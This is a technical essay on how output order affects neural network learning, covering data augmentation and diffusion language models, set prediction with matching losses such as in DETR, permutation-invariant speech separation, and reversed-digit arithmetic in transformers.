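Text differs from a set because each word has a position. If a model receives the position as input and predicts only the word that belongs there, it doesn't have to predict the order, so varying the order adds no ln n! penalty. The model still has more prediction problems to learn, but each text also gives it more training examples. Training on altered versions of the same examples in this way is called data augmentation.

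During training, a masked diffusion language model hides a random share of the tokens in a text and predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. A text of L tokens has 2^L possible patterns of visible and hidden tokens, but it gives a left-to-right model only L prefixes to predict from.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on small collections of web text. After one epoch on 100 million tokens, diffusion was far worse, with a loss of 10.65 on held-out text compared with 7.07 for the left-to-right model. The best left-to-right model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and further training made left-to-right models worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs.

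A second experiment isolated order more directly. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained ordinary autoregressive models of 278 million parameters on between 1 and 16 token orders, then tested them all from left to right. Training on more orders lowered held-out loss and delayed overfitting, the point at which further training makes held-out results worse. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion models. All the models were the same size and trained for 100 epochs, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

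But these orders were much less varied than fully random ones. One was left to right, and the others came from adding random noise to the token positions. Even in the most scrambled order, the noise typically moved a token by only about 15 places in a text of 2,048 tokens. The 16 orders also stayed the same throughout training, and a model could infer from the first few tokens which one was in use. Not knowing the order in advance adds at most ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, to the total loss over a text. The experiment therefore supports using a small set of orders close to left to right, but doesn't show that every order is useful.

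### Order, noise or extra computation?

Diffusion models differ from left-to-right models in more than order. The best diffusion model in the 100-million-token comparison used about 29 times as much training computation as the best left-to-right model. Training the left-to-right model for longer would not have made it match the diffusion model, because it was already overfitting. But diffusion models also process text in both directions and hide part of their input, and either difference could help.

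Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, attribute diffusion models' advantage on limited data to a combination of varied orders, more computation per text and the random hiding of tokens. They acknowledge that the first two are hard to separate from everything else. In their tests with one-billion-parameter models, a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion different tokens matched a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. Left-to-right models still did better when new text was plentiful. They estimate that diffusion needs more than 100 times as much training computation to reach its full potential, and they found that it also eventually overfits.

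One experiment tested the effect of noise alone by hiding some of the input tokens of left-to-right models. Hiding 10% helped, but the models still performed much worse than diffusion models. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also helped but didn't close the gap.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six language tests:

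| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 46.83% |
| Left-to-right, random input tokens hidden | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Left-to-right, stronger weight decay | 49.95% |
| Left-to-right, 10% dropout | 51.30% |

A model that still predicted from left to right got nearly all of diffusion's advantage when tokens were hidden. Dropout gave a larger gain than diffusion did, without changing the prediction order.

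This is a serious objection to the order explanation, but the comparison may underestimate diffusion. Gao and colleagues applied the extra dropout and weight decay only to left-to-right models, and 120 epochs may be too few for diffusion to reach its best performance. They also used three times as much text as Ni and colleagues did in their noise tests. Ni and colleagues found that diffusion takes longer to overtake left-to-right models as the amount of unique text grows, so the difference in data size may explain some of the disagreement.

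A more recent study, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the comparison with diffusion. It kept the same left-to-right architecture with 150 million parameters, changed only how the 75 million training tokens were presented, and tested every model on ordinary left-to-right prediction.

| Training method | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
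|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4.015 | 16 |
| Middle section moved to the end in half the texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| Half the texts reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| 15% of input tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 5% replaced, half reversed, some targets further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Reversing half the texts, with a marker at the start to indicate the direction, helped. Replacing random tokens without changing the order helped more. The best result combined both with a third method, in which the model sometimes predicted a token several places ahead. However, adding reversal improved the result only at the lower of two replacement rates. It helped when 5% of tokens were replaced, but raised the loss from 3.841 to 3.887 when 15% were.

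Random replacement also reduced overfitting in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026). A model with 134 million parameters was trained 32 times on the same 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its held-out loss rose from a minimum of 4.97 to 7.80 without replacement, and from 4.84 to 6.42 with it. Training on new orders is therefore one of several ways to make repeated data harder to memorize, and it was not the most effective one in the direct comparison by Chen and colleagues.

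### When resampling helps and when it hurts

Resampling can help most when a network with spare capacity sees the same examples many times. In a single pass, it is equivalent to freezing the order, because each example appears only once. After only a few repetitions, there may still be little memorization to prevent. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that training left-to-right models on text repeated about four times was almost as beneficial as training them on new text.

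The difficulty of each order also matters. A network that can multiply two primes but not factor their product gains little from training in both directions, because half its training is on a calculation it cannot do. When some orders are much easier than others, using a canonical order or choosing among a few good ones is likely to work better than sampling from all n! orders. If the orders are about equally easy, resampling does less harm and can help a model recover after missing an element.

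Resampling targets can be unsuitable for some networks because of how they produce answers. A network trained with squared error learns to output an average of the correct targets, and one that fills positions independently produces invalid combinations of them. An autoregressive model can handle resampling, but it needs enough training to cover many more partial answers. With little training, resampling can hurt more than it helps, as it did for diffusion after one epoch.

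Resampling the order also doesn't stop a network from memorizing each training document's set of tags. The network can write those tags in any order without learning how to choose them. Specifying which five of 90 tags are in a set can take up to 25.4 bits, compared with 6.91 for their order.

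## How can a network be trained to output a set?

Sorting the elements gives every set a single target, so the network has no arbitrary orders to memorize and squared error doesn't make it average over different orders. This works for labels such as document tags, but less well for elements that vary smoothly, such as points or the boxes around objects in an image. A small change in two such elements can swap their places in the sorted order even when they are far apart, which makes the target jump.

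Take two points at opposite ends of a circle's diameter. At angle θ, they form the set

{(cos θ, sin θ), (−cos θ, −sin θ)}

Suppose a network computes its outputs from a set of two opposite points on a circle, with one output slot for each point, and slot 1 follows the first point as the pair rotates. After half a turn, each point has moved to the other's starting place. The set is the same as at the start, so the network must output the same list. If slot 1 had followed its point the whole way, it would now be on the opposite side, so the slots must exchange points somewhere during the half-turn. When they do, each output jumps across the whole circle, although the set has barely changed.

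Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, named this the responsibility problem, because each slot is responsible for one element and that responsibility has to change abruptly. The same jump occurs after a quarter-turn of a square, or 1/n of a turn of a regular polygon with n corners, so more corners mean more frequent jumps. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. The outputs on that slope are wrong; for example, both slots may hold the center of the circle halfway through an exchange.

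### Every ordering jumps somewhere

Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023) prove in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* that every function assigning each point in a set of n points to one of n ordered slots is discontinuous if the points have two or more dimensions, so a cleverer ordering rule cannot avoid the problem. Each such function is discontinuous at uncountably many sets (too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on).

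The proof has two cases. In one, the function sorts all points by a single consistent order. The proof uses an earlier result that any such order compares points on one coordinate and breaks ties with the next, for some choice of axes. For example, let a = (0, 0) and b = (0, 1). The points tie on the first coordinate, so the second coordinate puts a first. If b moves slightly to the left, to (−0.001, 1), then b comes first. The set has changed by 0.001, but each slot's output has changed by about 1. The same construction works wherever a lies, so the function has uncountably many jumps.

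In the other case, the function has no consistent order, so it lists a before b in one set and b before a in another, depending on the remaining elements. If a and b stay still while the remaining elements move gradually from their places in the first set to their places in the second, the order of a and b has to flip at some moment, and at least one of them suddenly changes slot.

The result about orders covers only orders that respect vector addition, and a rule for listing points may not respect it. The half-turn argument applies to any rule. The rule must jump at least once on every circle, and there are uncountably many possible radii. If the set has more than two points, the argument still works with the other points fixed outside the circle.

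The theorem doesn't apply to sets of single numbers, because two numbers on a line can't swap order without first being equal. As x rises from 2 to 4, the sorted form of {3, x} goes from (2, 3) through (3, 3) to (3, 4). The slots exchange elements when both equal 3, so the output doesn't jump. The theorem doesn't apply to labels either, since no continuous path leads from the tag "joy" to the tag "pride". So the objection applies to boxes and points, and sorting remains sound for the tag sets discussed earlier.

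### Matching predictions to targets

Instead of choosing an order before training, we can let the loss pair predictions with targets. Suppose a network outputs (2, 9, 5) and the dataset lists the targets as (5, 1, 9). In the listed order, the total absolute error is 3 + 8 + 4 = 15, although two of the three predictions are exactly right. A matching loss starts by computing the error of every possible pair:

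| Prediction | Target 5 | Target 1 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

It then picks one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as small as possible. The six ways of doing this give totals of 1, 7, 9, 15, 15 and 15. The best one pairs 2 with 1, 9 with 9 and 5 with 5. Training treats this pairing as fixed while it adjusts the network, so it moves the 2 toward 1 and leaves the other predictions alone. In general, for an error measure d, the loss is

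L(ŷ, y) = min over π of Σᵢ d(ŷᵢ, yπ(i))

where π ranges over all permutations. Listing the targets in a different order only rearranges the columns of the table, so the loss stays the same.

Trying every pairing quickly becomes impractical, since 20 elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows with n³, which is 8,000 for 20 elements. It can do this because the total is a sum over separate pairs. The search over orders by Vinyals and colleagues had no such shortcut, because each token's probability depended on the tokens before it.

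Even n³ steps can be too many for large sets, and a common substitute is the Chamfer loss. It measures the distance from each prediction to the nearest target and from each target to the nearest prediction, and adds them all up:

L(ŷ, y) = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ŷᵢ − yⱼ‖² + Σⱼ minᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Computing the Chamfer loss takes about n² comparisons, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. But several predictions may share the same nearest target, so the loss doesn't account for how often an element occurs. For example, the Chamfer loss between {1, 5, 5} and {1, 1, 5} is zero because every value in each collection also appears in the other. Under one-to-one matching, their total absolute error is 4.

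Near-duplicates cause the same problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues turned handwritten digits into sets of about 133 points and trained networks to reproduce them. A network trained on the Chamfer loss reached a lower Chamfer loss than their own method (0.30 against 0.42, in ten-thousandths), but its digits looked clearly worse and often had too few distinct points. When the networks also had to output whether each element was a real point or padding, their method had the lower Chamfer loss too, at 0.28 against 0.87 for the Chamfer-trained network.

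### Why the loss alone doesn't remove the jump

An order-invariant loss lets the network choose which output slot produces which element, without penalizing it for using a different order from the dataset's. But if the network still computes a fixed list of outputs from the input, the theorem applies to every assignment it could choose, so the jump remains.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training auto-encoders, which compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it, on regular polygons. All the polygons in a training run had the same size, center and number of corners, so the code needed only one number, for the rotation. The standard networks had a fixed output slot for each corner. The table gives the Chamfer error in hundredths and, for comparison, includes the error for a polygon with the right size but a random rotation.

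| Corners | FSPool | Fixed slots, matching loss | Fixed slots, Chamfer loss | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.517 | 1.189 | 72.848 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.400 | 1.771 | 19.866 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.274 | 5.112 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 1.266 | 1.272 | 1.271 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.316 | 0.322 |

With 16 or more corners, the fixed-slot networks produced the same polygon for every input, so they did no better than a random rotation. Larger layers, a larger code and different learning rates did not help at 16 corners. The networks did not reproduce the polygons they trained on, so this is a failure to fit. With four corners, the networks partly succeeded, and Zhang and colleagues found the sudden exchange of slots that their argument predicts.

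FSPool avoids the problem by making the output order follow the input order. For each feature, its encoder sorts the values across all the elements, multiplies each value by a learned weight for its rank and adds up the results. The resulting code is the same for any order of the elements. The decoder uses a record of the sorting to reverse it, so each element returns in the position where it entered. If the elements are the corners of a square, a quarter-turn gives the same four corners in different slots, and the output changes without a jump along the way. Ordinary squared error is therefore enough for training.

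The record of the sorting bypasses the code, so it could in principle carry the information that the code is meant to carry. Zhang and colleagues checked this by setting the code to zero, and the network could no longer train. A more serious limitation is that the decoder needs the original set, so it can't predict a set from an image alone.

### Interchangeable slots

Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, removed this limitation by running an encoder backward. One network turns the image into a vector z. A second network, g, turns any set into a vector of the same length, regardless of the order of its elements. To make a prediction, the method starts from a learned initial set Y and changes its elements step by step so that g(Y) moves closer to z:

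Y ← Y − η × gradient of ‖g(Y) − z‖² with respect to Y

Here η sets the size of each step, and the method takes ten steps during training. Because g ignores order, swapping two elements of Y swaps their gradients and changes nothing else, so an element's slot number doesn't affect how it is updated. An outer training loop adjusts both networks so that the final set matches the target and g maps the true set close to z.

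They tested the method on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with up to ten simple objects, using 70,000 images for training and 15,000 for evaluation. All the networks used the same matching loss. They were scored by average precision, which rises when a network finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. After an evaluation error was corrected, the method scored 94.0% when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least half, compared with 87.6% for a network with fixed slots. When the required overlap was 80%, the method scored 58.9% and the fixed-slot network scored 15.1%.

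The difference was largest when the networks had to list each object's position, shape, color, size and material. When position was ignored, the new method scored 82.5%, the fixed-slot network 3.6% and an LSTM that wrote the objects one at a time 4.0%. The new method ran thirty steps at test time to reach 82.5%, and scored 76.4% with the ten steps used in training.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the slots, because the method also does more computation per image. *FSPool* tested an earlier version of the method with three encoders that all treated the elements as interchangeable, and the choice of encoder greatly affected the results. After ten steps, the version with the sorting-based encoder scored 72.8% on object properties, compared with 44.6% when a sum replaced the sorting and 3.0% when a maximum replaced it.

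### Separating equal elements

The sum may do worse because it can't separate elements that coincide. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a function that pushes two numbers apart by subtracting 1 from the smaller and adding 1 to the larger. It turns [1, 2] into [0, 3] and [2, 1] into [3, 0], as a permutation-equivariant function would, but it also turns [0, 0] into [−1, 1]. A strictly equivariant function can't do this, because swapping the two zeros leaves the input unchanged but would have to change the output to [1, −1].

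A strictly equivariant function f satisfies f(PX) = P f(X) for every permutation P, so it gives equal elements equal outputs. If it is also continuous, it has difficulty separating similar elements. Zhang and colleagues argue for a weaker condition, multiset equivariance, named after multisets, which are sets that may contain repeats. It requires that for every permutation P₁ there is a permutation P₂ that rearranges the input in the same way, P₁X = P₂X, and satisfies f(P₁X) = P₂ f(X). This is the same as strict equivariance when all the elements differ, but it allows the outputs for equal elements to come in any order.

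Sorting meets this weaker condition. The gradient of "larger number minus smaller number" is +1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller, however close they are. If the numbers are equal, the sorting algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily, so they still get different gradients. Summing the same function over all elements instead gives equal elements the same gradient, so they never separate.

This also explains how a network can output sets despite the theorem. The function that pushes numbers apart sends [0, 0] to [−1, 1] but [ε, 0] to [1 + ε, −1]. Even if ε is tiny, the output changes by a total of 4 + ε as a list, but by only ε as a multiset. The theorem requires the list to jump, and a network with an internal sorting step can make that jump exactly while the set changes continuously.

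They tested the distinction on a counting task. The input has 64 elements, each from one of four classes, and the network has to number the elements within each class, so that a, a, b becomes (a, 0), (a, 1), (b, 0). The table shows the share of inputs for which the network got every element right, for three training set sizes.

| Network | Base amount | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
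| Transformer without positions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Transformer with random positions | 28.5% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Transformer with ordinary positions | 0.0% | 46.4% | 94.4% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 0.0% | 25.1% | 97.9% |
| Deep Set Prediction Network | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Improved version (iDSPN) | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.9% |

A transformer without positions gives equal elements equal outputs, and no amount of data changes that. Ordinary positions distinguish the elements, but the network then has to learn that their order is irrelevant. It needed about 100 times as much data to come close to iDSPN. The table reports only accuracy on new inputs, so the zero scores with the base amount of data could reflect either memorization or a failure to fit the training data.

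On CLEVR, iDSPN scored 76.9% when every property had to be right and the position had to be within 0.125 units, compared with 7.9% for the best version of Slot Attention, a strictly equivariant method. Multiset equivariance can't fully explain the gap, because the original Deep Set Prediction Network also has it and scored below 3%. Much of the gain came from better optimization. iDSPN computes the training gradient from the final set alone, without storing the steps that led to it, so it can take more and better steps with the same memory. But iDSPN performed worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced its sorting step with strictly equivariant alternatives. They describe multiset prediction as "fundamentally discontinuous" and leave open how the discontinuities affect training.

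### Object queries in DETR

The best-known use of a matching loss is DETR, a transformer-based object detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). Earlier detectors proposed many overlapping boxes and then deleted near-duplicates with a hand-written rule. DETR outputs exactly 100 predictions in parallel, each with a box and a class, which can be "no object". No COCO training image has more than 63 objects, and most have far fewer, so most predictions should be "no object".

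During training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs each real object with one prediction, favoring pairs in which the prediction gives the correct class a high probability and its box is close to the true one. The loss then pushes each matched prediction toward its object's class and box, and every unmatched prediction toward "no object". Because only one prediction can match each object, a second copy of a correct box counts as an error. Attention between the slots helps the network avoid such copies. Carion and colleagues found that applying the old duplicate-removal rule to DETR's output helped after the first decoder layer but slightly lowered precision after the last.

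DETR reached an average precision of 42.0, the same as a strengthened version of the established detector Faster R-CNN with a similar number of parameters. DETR scored higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6).

DETR's slots are only partly interchangeable. The decoder applies the same computation to all of them, and the loss doesn't depend on how they are numbered. But each slot starts from its own learned vector, called an object query. Without these vectors, all the slots would give the same output. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) notes that the queries stay the same for all test images. The image therefore determines the output as an ordered list, and the theorem applies. Carion and colleagues found that each slot specialized in certain regions and box sizes.

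Spare slots probably make the jumps less severe. If an object moves from one slot's region into another's, the first slot's confidence can fall as the second's rises. Neither box has to cross the image, but the detector may briefly report the object twice or miss it.

Carion and colleagues also tested DETR on a synthetic image of 24 giraffes. It found all of them, although no training image had more than 13. A single image is limited evidence, but a network that had only memorized typical arrangements of giraffes should have failed on it. The result also shows that the slots had not specialized strongly by class.

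### Separating speakers

Speech researchers faced the same problem a few years earlier. A network receives a recording of two people talking at once and outputs two signals, one for each speaker. The training data includes a clean recording of each voice, but nothing determines which should come first. *Multi-talker Speech Separation with Utterance-level Permutation Invariant Training* (2017) explains that a fixed order, such as the woman first and the man second, can work in simple cases. It fails when the training set has many speakers of both genders, because two women or two men have no natural order.

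Permutation-invariant training computes the error for every assignment of voices to outputs and trains on the lowest one. *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) points out that this takes less computation than it might seem. Most of the computation goes into comparing long signals, and S speakers need only S² comparisons to get the total error for each of the S! assignments. With three speakers, nine comparisons give the totals for all six assignments.

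If a network separates the speakers in a recording one short segment at a time, and the loss chooses an assignment of outputs to speakers for each segment, a speaker can switch outputs from one segment to the next. Choosing a single assignment for the whole utterance trains the network to keep each speaker in the same output throughout.

### Unstable matching early in training

A matching loss pairs outputs with targets based on the network's current predictions, which are poor at first. Suppose the targets are {1, 9} and an untrained network outputs (4.9, 5.1). Pairing 4.9 with 1 and 5.1 with 9 gives a total absolute error of 7.8, and the opposite pairing gives 8.2, so training pushes the first output down and the second up. If an update for another example changes the outputs to (5.1, 4.9), the best pairing reverses, and training pushes both outputs the other way.

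*Interrupted and cascaded permutation invariant training for speech separation* (2019) describes this effect in speech. Early in training, the possible assignments had nearly equal losses, so the choice between them was close to random. Even after 20 or 30 epochs, the assignments for a large share of recordings reversed from one epoch to the next. *Probabilistic Permutation Invariant Training for Speech Separation* (2019) also describes wrong assignments as more likely in the first iterations.

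One remedy is to fix the pairing of outputs with targets for part of training. *Stabilizing Label Assignment for Speech Separation by Self-supervised Pre-training* (2020) describes a three-stage version, in which permutation-invariant training first finds good assignments, a network then trains with those assignments fixed, and its parameters initialize another round of permutation-invariant training. This reduced switching between assignments but made training several times longer. The paper's alternative is self-supervised pre-training, so that the network's first outputs are already informative when separation training begins.

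DETR was also slow to train. It usually needed 500 epochs on COCO, compared with 12 for the original Faster R-CNN. In *DN-DETR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attributed part of this to unstable matching. They counted how many predictions in each image changed matches between consecutive epochs. This count is at most twice the number of objects, because when an object moves from one prediction to another, the matches of both predictions change.

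Their remedy adds an easier task to the usual one. They randomly shift and resize the true boxes, change some of the class labels, and feed the results to the decoder as extra queries. Each extra query's target is the object it came from, so this task needs no matching. A mask keeps information about the answers from reaching the ordinary queries. With this method, the matching between queries and objects changed less often, average precision rose by 1.9 points in the same setting, and the detector matched its baseline in half as many epochs.

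The extra task also taught queries to look for objects nearby, which Li and colleagues count as a separate benefit, so the improvement doesn't prove that instability was the main cause. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) had earlier tested the matching more directly by taking the pairs from a fully trained DETR, so that they no longer fluctuated. This helped in the first epochs but made little difference to the final result. Unstable matching therefore seems to explain part of the slow start, while other causes, such as inefficient attention, explain much of the rest.

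One-to-one matching also gives the network few positive examples, since each object trains only one slot. *NMS Strikes Back* replaced one-to-one matching with a simpler rule that assigns an object to every prediction that overlaps it enough. Training became faster and precision improved considerably, but the method again needed a step to remove duplicate predictions.

*S23DR 2026* (2026) applies denoising to a DETR-style network that predicts the edges of three-dimensional wireframes. For each true edge, the network receives five slightly altered copies to restore and five copies with larger alterations to reject as background. The coordinate loss on this task fell from about 2.07 to 1.25 over the first 15 epochs. The network therefore improved at restoring edges, but this loss does not measure how much denoising stabilized the matching.

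### Settings that are interchangeable

The clearest test of how symmetry harms an ordinary network uses music synthesizers. A synthesizer often contains several identical oscillators, each with its own frequency, volume and waveform, and adds their sounds, so swapping the settings of two oscillators does not change the result. With 16 oscillators, one sound has 16! (about 20.9 trillion) equivalent arrangements of settings.

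In *Audio synthesizer inversion in symmetric parameter spaces with approximately equivariant flow matching*, Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2025) trained networks to recover a synthesizer's settings from its sound. They used 4, 8, 16 or 32 oscillators and made two versions of the task. In one, every oscillator could have any frequency. In the other, each had its own frequency band, so the first was always the lowest and no two could be exchanged. The two versions were otherwise nearly the same, so comparing them tests the effect of symmetry better than comparing unrelated datasets would.

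A network trained with squared error did very well when the oscillators had separate bands and poorly when they were interchangeable. Sorting the oscillators by frequency and using a Chamfer loss each helped in the symmetric case, but neither came close to solving it. Hayes and colleagues didn't test a one-to-one matching loss in this comparison, so some of the Chamfer network's errors may occur because the loss ignores repeats.

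The best results in the symmetric case came from a continuous normalizing flow. It starts from random numbers and gradually moves them toward an answer, guided by a network that receives the sound. Different random starts can lead to different equivalent settings, so the model doesn't have to average them. Hayes and colleagues guided the flow with a transformer without position information, which made the oscillators interchangeable, so rearranging the random numbers rearranges the answer in the same way.

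The training data makes every order of the oscillators equally likely. The equivariant flow does too, by construction, so it only has to learn the set. A flow guided by an ordinary network also avoided averaging, but it had to learn the symmetry from data and performed worse.

The theorem still applies with random starts, because for any one start the output is a continuous function of the sound. But different starts switch order at different sounds, so presumably only a few starts fail on any given sound. A fixed-slot network fails every time on the sounds where its output would have to jump.

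Treating the oscillators as interchangeable hurt performance on the task with separate bands, because the equivariant flow couldn't tell them apart. The Chamfer loss had the same problem. This matters in practice because real synthesizers have some settings that are interchangeable, some that are not, and some that are interchangeable only when another control has a certain value. Hayes and colleagues therefore let the model learn which settings to treat alike. It started with nearly complete symmetry and broke it during training where the data required. It matched the best models on both tasks. On Surge XT, a full-featured synthesizer that musicians use, it reproduced sounds more accurately than the regression and generative methods they compared it with.

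### Sets can still be memorized

With an order-invariant loss, the network doesn't have to learn an arbitrary order, which frees capacity. But it can still memorize which elements belong in each set, as it can with resampled orders. For example, a lookup table that maps each training image to its boxes has a matching loss of zero on the training set, just as a perfect detector does.

Suppose we gave every training image the boxes of another image chosen at random. The matching loss would work as before, and a large enough network could still bring it close to zero. But the network would fail on new images, because there would be no rule to find.

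## Why does writing the last digit first help with arithmetic?

A number usually starts with its most significant digit, but the reversed format starts with the least significant one. Each sum has exactly one correct target in either format, so any difference in results must come from how hard the digits are to compute and learn.

### How a carry reaches the first digit

Adding 4567 and 5433 gives 10000, while adding 4567 and 5432 gives 9999. Changing the last digit of one number here changes every digit of the answer. A model that writes the answer in the usual order therefore has to compute whether the last digits of the two numbers produce a carry before it writes anything.

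The method that children learn at school works from the other end. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in position i, counted from the right, and let cᵢ be the carry into that position. The output digit sᵢ and the next carry are

sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

| Digits added | 4567 + 5433 | 4567 + 5432 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 7 + 3 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | 7 + 2 = 9, write 9 |
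| Third | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | 6 + 3 = 9, write 9 |
| Second | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | 5 + 4 = 9, write 9 |
| First | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 | 4 + 5 = 9, write 9 |
| None left | Write 1 | Stop |

The reversed target 00001 follows these steps exactly. Each digit depends on two input digits and a carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn, however long the numbers are.

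The target doesn't include the carries, but the model can recover them from the input digits and the output it has already written. A pair of digits that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, and a pair that sums to 8 or less never does. If the pair sums to 9, the model can check the digit it wrote for that pair. A 0 means a carry came in and was passed on, and a 9 means there was no carry. Zhou and colleagues compare the most recent output digit to a built-in scratchpad.

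In the usual order, the model has no such record when it writes its first token. It has to check the pairs of digits from the left until it finds one that doesn't sum to 9. If that pair sums to 10 or more, a carry reaches the front of the answer. In 4567 + 5433, the model has to check three pairs that sum to 9 before it reaches 7 + 3.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, prove that any algorithm that writes the most significant digit first needs access to all the input digits from the start. A transformer has that access, because it can see the whole problem before it begins to answer, but the usual order requires more computation. Zhou and colleagues wrote programs for both orders in RASP-L, a small programming language limited to operations that transformers can easily represent and learn. The program for the usual order relies on a transformer's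 ability to examine many pairs of digits in parallel, and it is much longer than the one for the reversed order.

Teacher forcing makes the usual digit order look easier than it is. Once the model receives the correct 1 at the start of 10000, it can tell that 4 + 5 = 9 produced a carry, and so must have received one. It can then follow the carry chain down through the remaining digits without finding where the carry began. Only the first token of a long chain therefore tests whether the model can find the carry, and a token-by-token score barely drops when the model gets that token wrong.

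### Why random tests hide the difference

Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so a random pair passes along an incoming carry with probability 1/10. The probability that k pairs in a row do so is 10⁻ᵏ, which is one in 1,000 for three pairs and one in ten billion for ten.

Suppose a model looks only three digit pairs ahead and guesses the carry when each of them sums to 9. It would get about one digit in 2,000 wrong. More than 97% of its answers to random 50-digit sums would be entirely correct, but it would have to guess the first digit of 4567 + 5433.

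Random training examples have the same gap. A model that writes in the usual order makes very few extra errors by ignoring distant digits, so training only weakly favors learning the full search. In the reversed format, even the longest carry chain consists of steps that are common in training. 10,000 random three-digit sums contain 30,000 steps, an average of 150 for each of the 200 cases.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found signs of this shortcut in three language models released in 2023 and 2024. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write one digit per token. On sums of three-digit numbers, both usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined the carry, but often failed when the tens digits summed to 9, as in 147 + 255 = 402. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the models'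 internal activations as the models wrote the first digit. The classifiers identified the last digit less than 24% of the time, so the models had probably not computed it yet.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. Their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. If the digits were equally likely instead, the figure would be 95%, so the match is looser than it seems, and the tests sorted by type of carry are better evidence. The third model, Llama-3-8B, writes three digits per token. It made similar errors when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds into the thousands, which belong to a different token.

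### The sharp transition in reversed addition

Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. When the answers were written in the usual order, its accuracy on new sums leveled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When they were written last digit first, the network couldn't add after training on 1,000 examples but was almost perfectly accurate with 4,000.

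Neither network could have reached these scores by memorizing answers, because 10,000 examples cover only 1% of the million possible sums. When Lee and colleagues left 500 numbers out of training, the reversed network still correctly answered every tested sum with those numbers. The other network's final score of 87% is close to the roughly 90% that a one-digit lookahead would achieve on random three-digit sums. This fits the shortcut explanation, although the experiment doesn't show what the network computed.

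Lee and colleagues also put a dollar sign at the start and end of each reversed example but not the ordinary ones, so part of the gap may come from these markers rather than from digit order. They had noticed earlier that padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length helped in both formats, and that a single symbol could replace the padding.

They explain the sharp transition by treating addition as a table with missing entries. Any entry follows from three others, as in

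2 + 7 = (2 + 5) + (3 + 7) − (3 + 5)

When few entries are known, most of the gaps are impossible to fill, but above a certain number of known entries, almost all can be worked out. For two-digit numbers, an algorithm for completing such tables and a transformer both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. This may explain why accuracy rises so suddenly, but it doesn't explain why reversing the digits helps, because the table contains the same sums in either digit order. The algorithm also can't handle a number that is missing from all the known entries, but the transformer could.

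The reversed network learned a narrower rule than the one taught at school. When Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from the last position of the training numbers but kept it elsewhere, the reversed network got only 66% of sums with a 5 in that position right, compared with 77% for the network trained in the usual order. The reversed network had evidently learned partly separate rules for separate positions. What it learned was also tied to the lengths of the numbers in its training. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that networks in the same study failed on eight-digit sums after training on up to seven digits, and on two-digit sums after training on one and three.

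### Multiplication

Reversal simplifies multiplication less than it simplifies addition. To find the last digit of 34 × 56, we need only 4 × 6 = 24, so we write 4 and carry 2. For the next digit, we need two products and the carry: 3 × 6 + 4 × 5 + 2 = 40. When both numbers have five digits, a middle digit of the answer can depend on five products. The carry can also exceed 9, and then the digit just written isn't enough to determine it.

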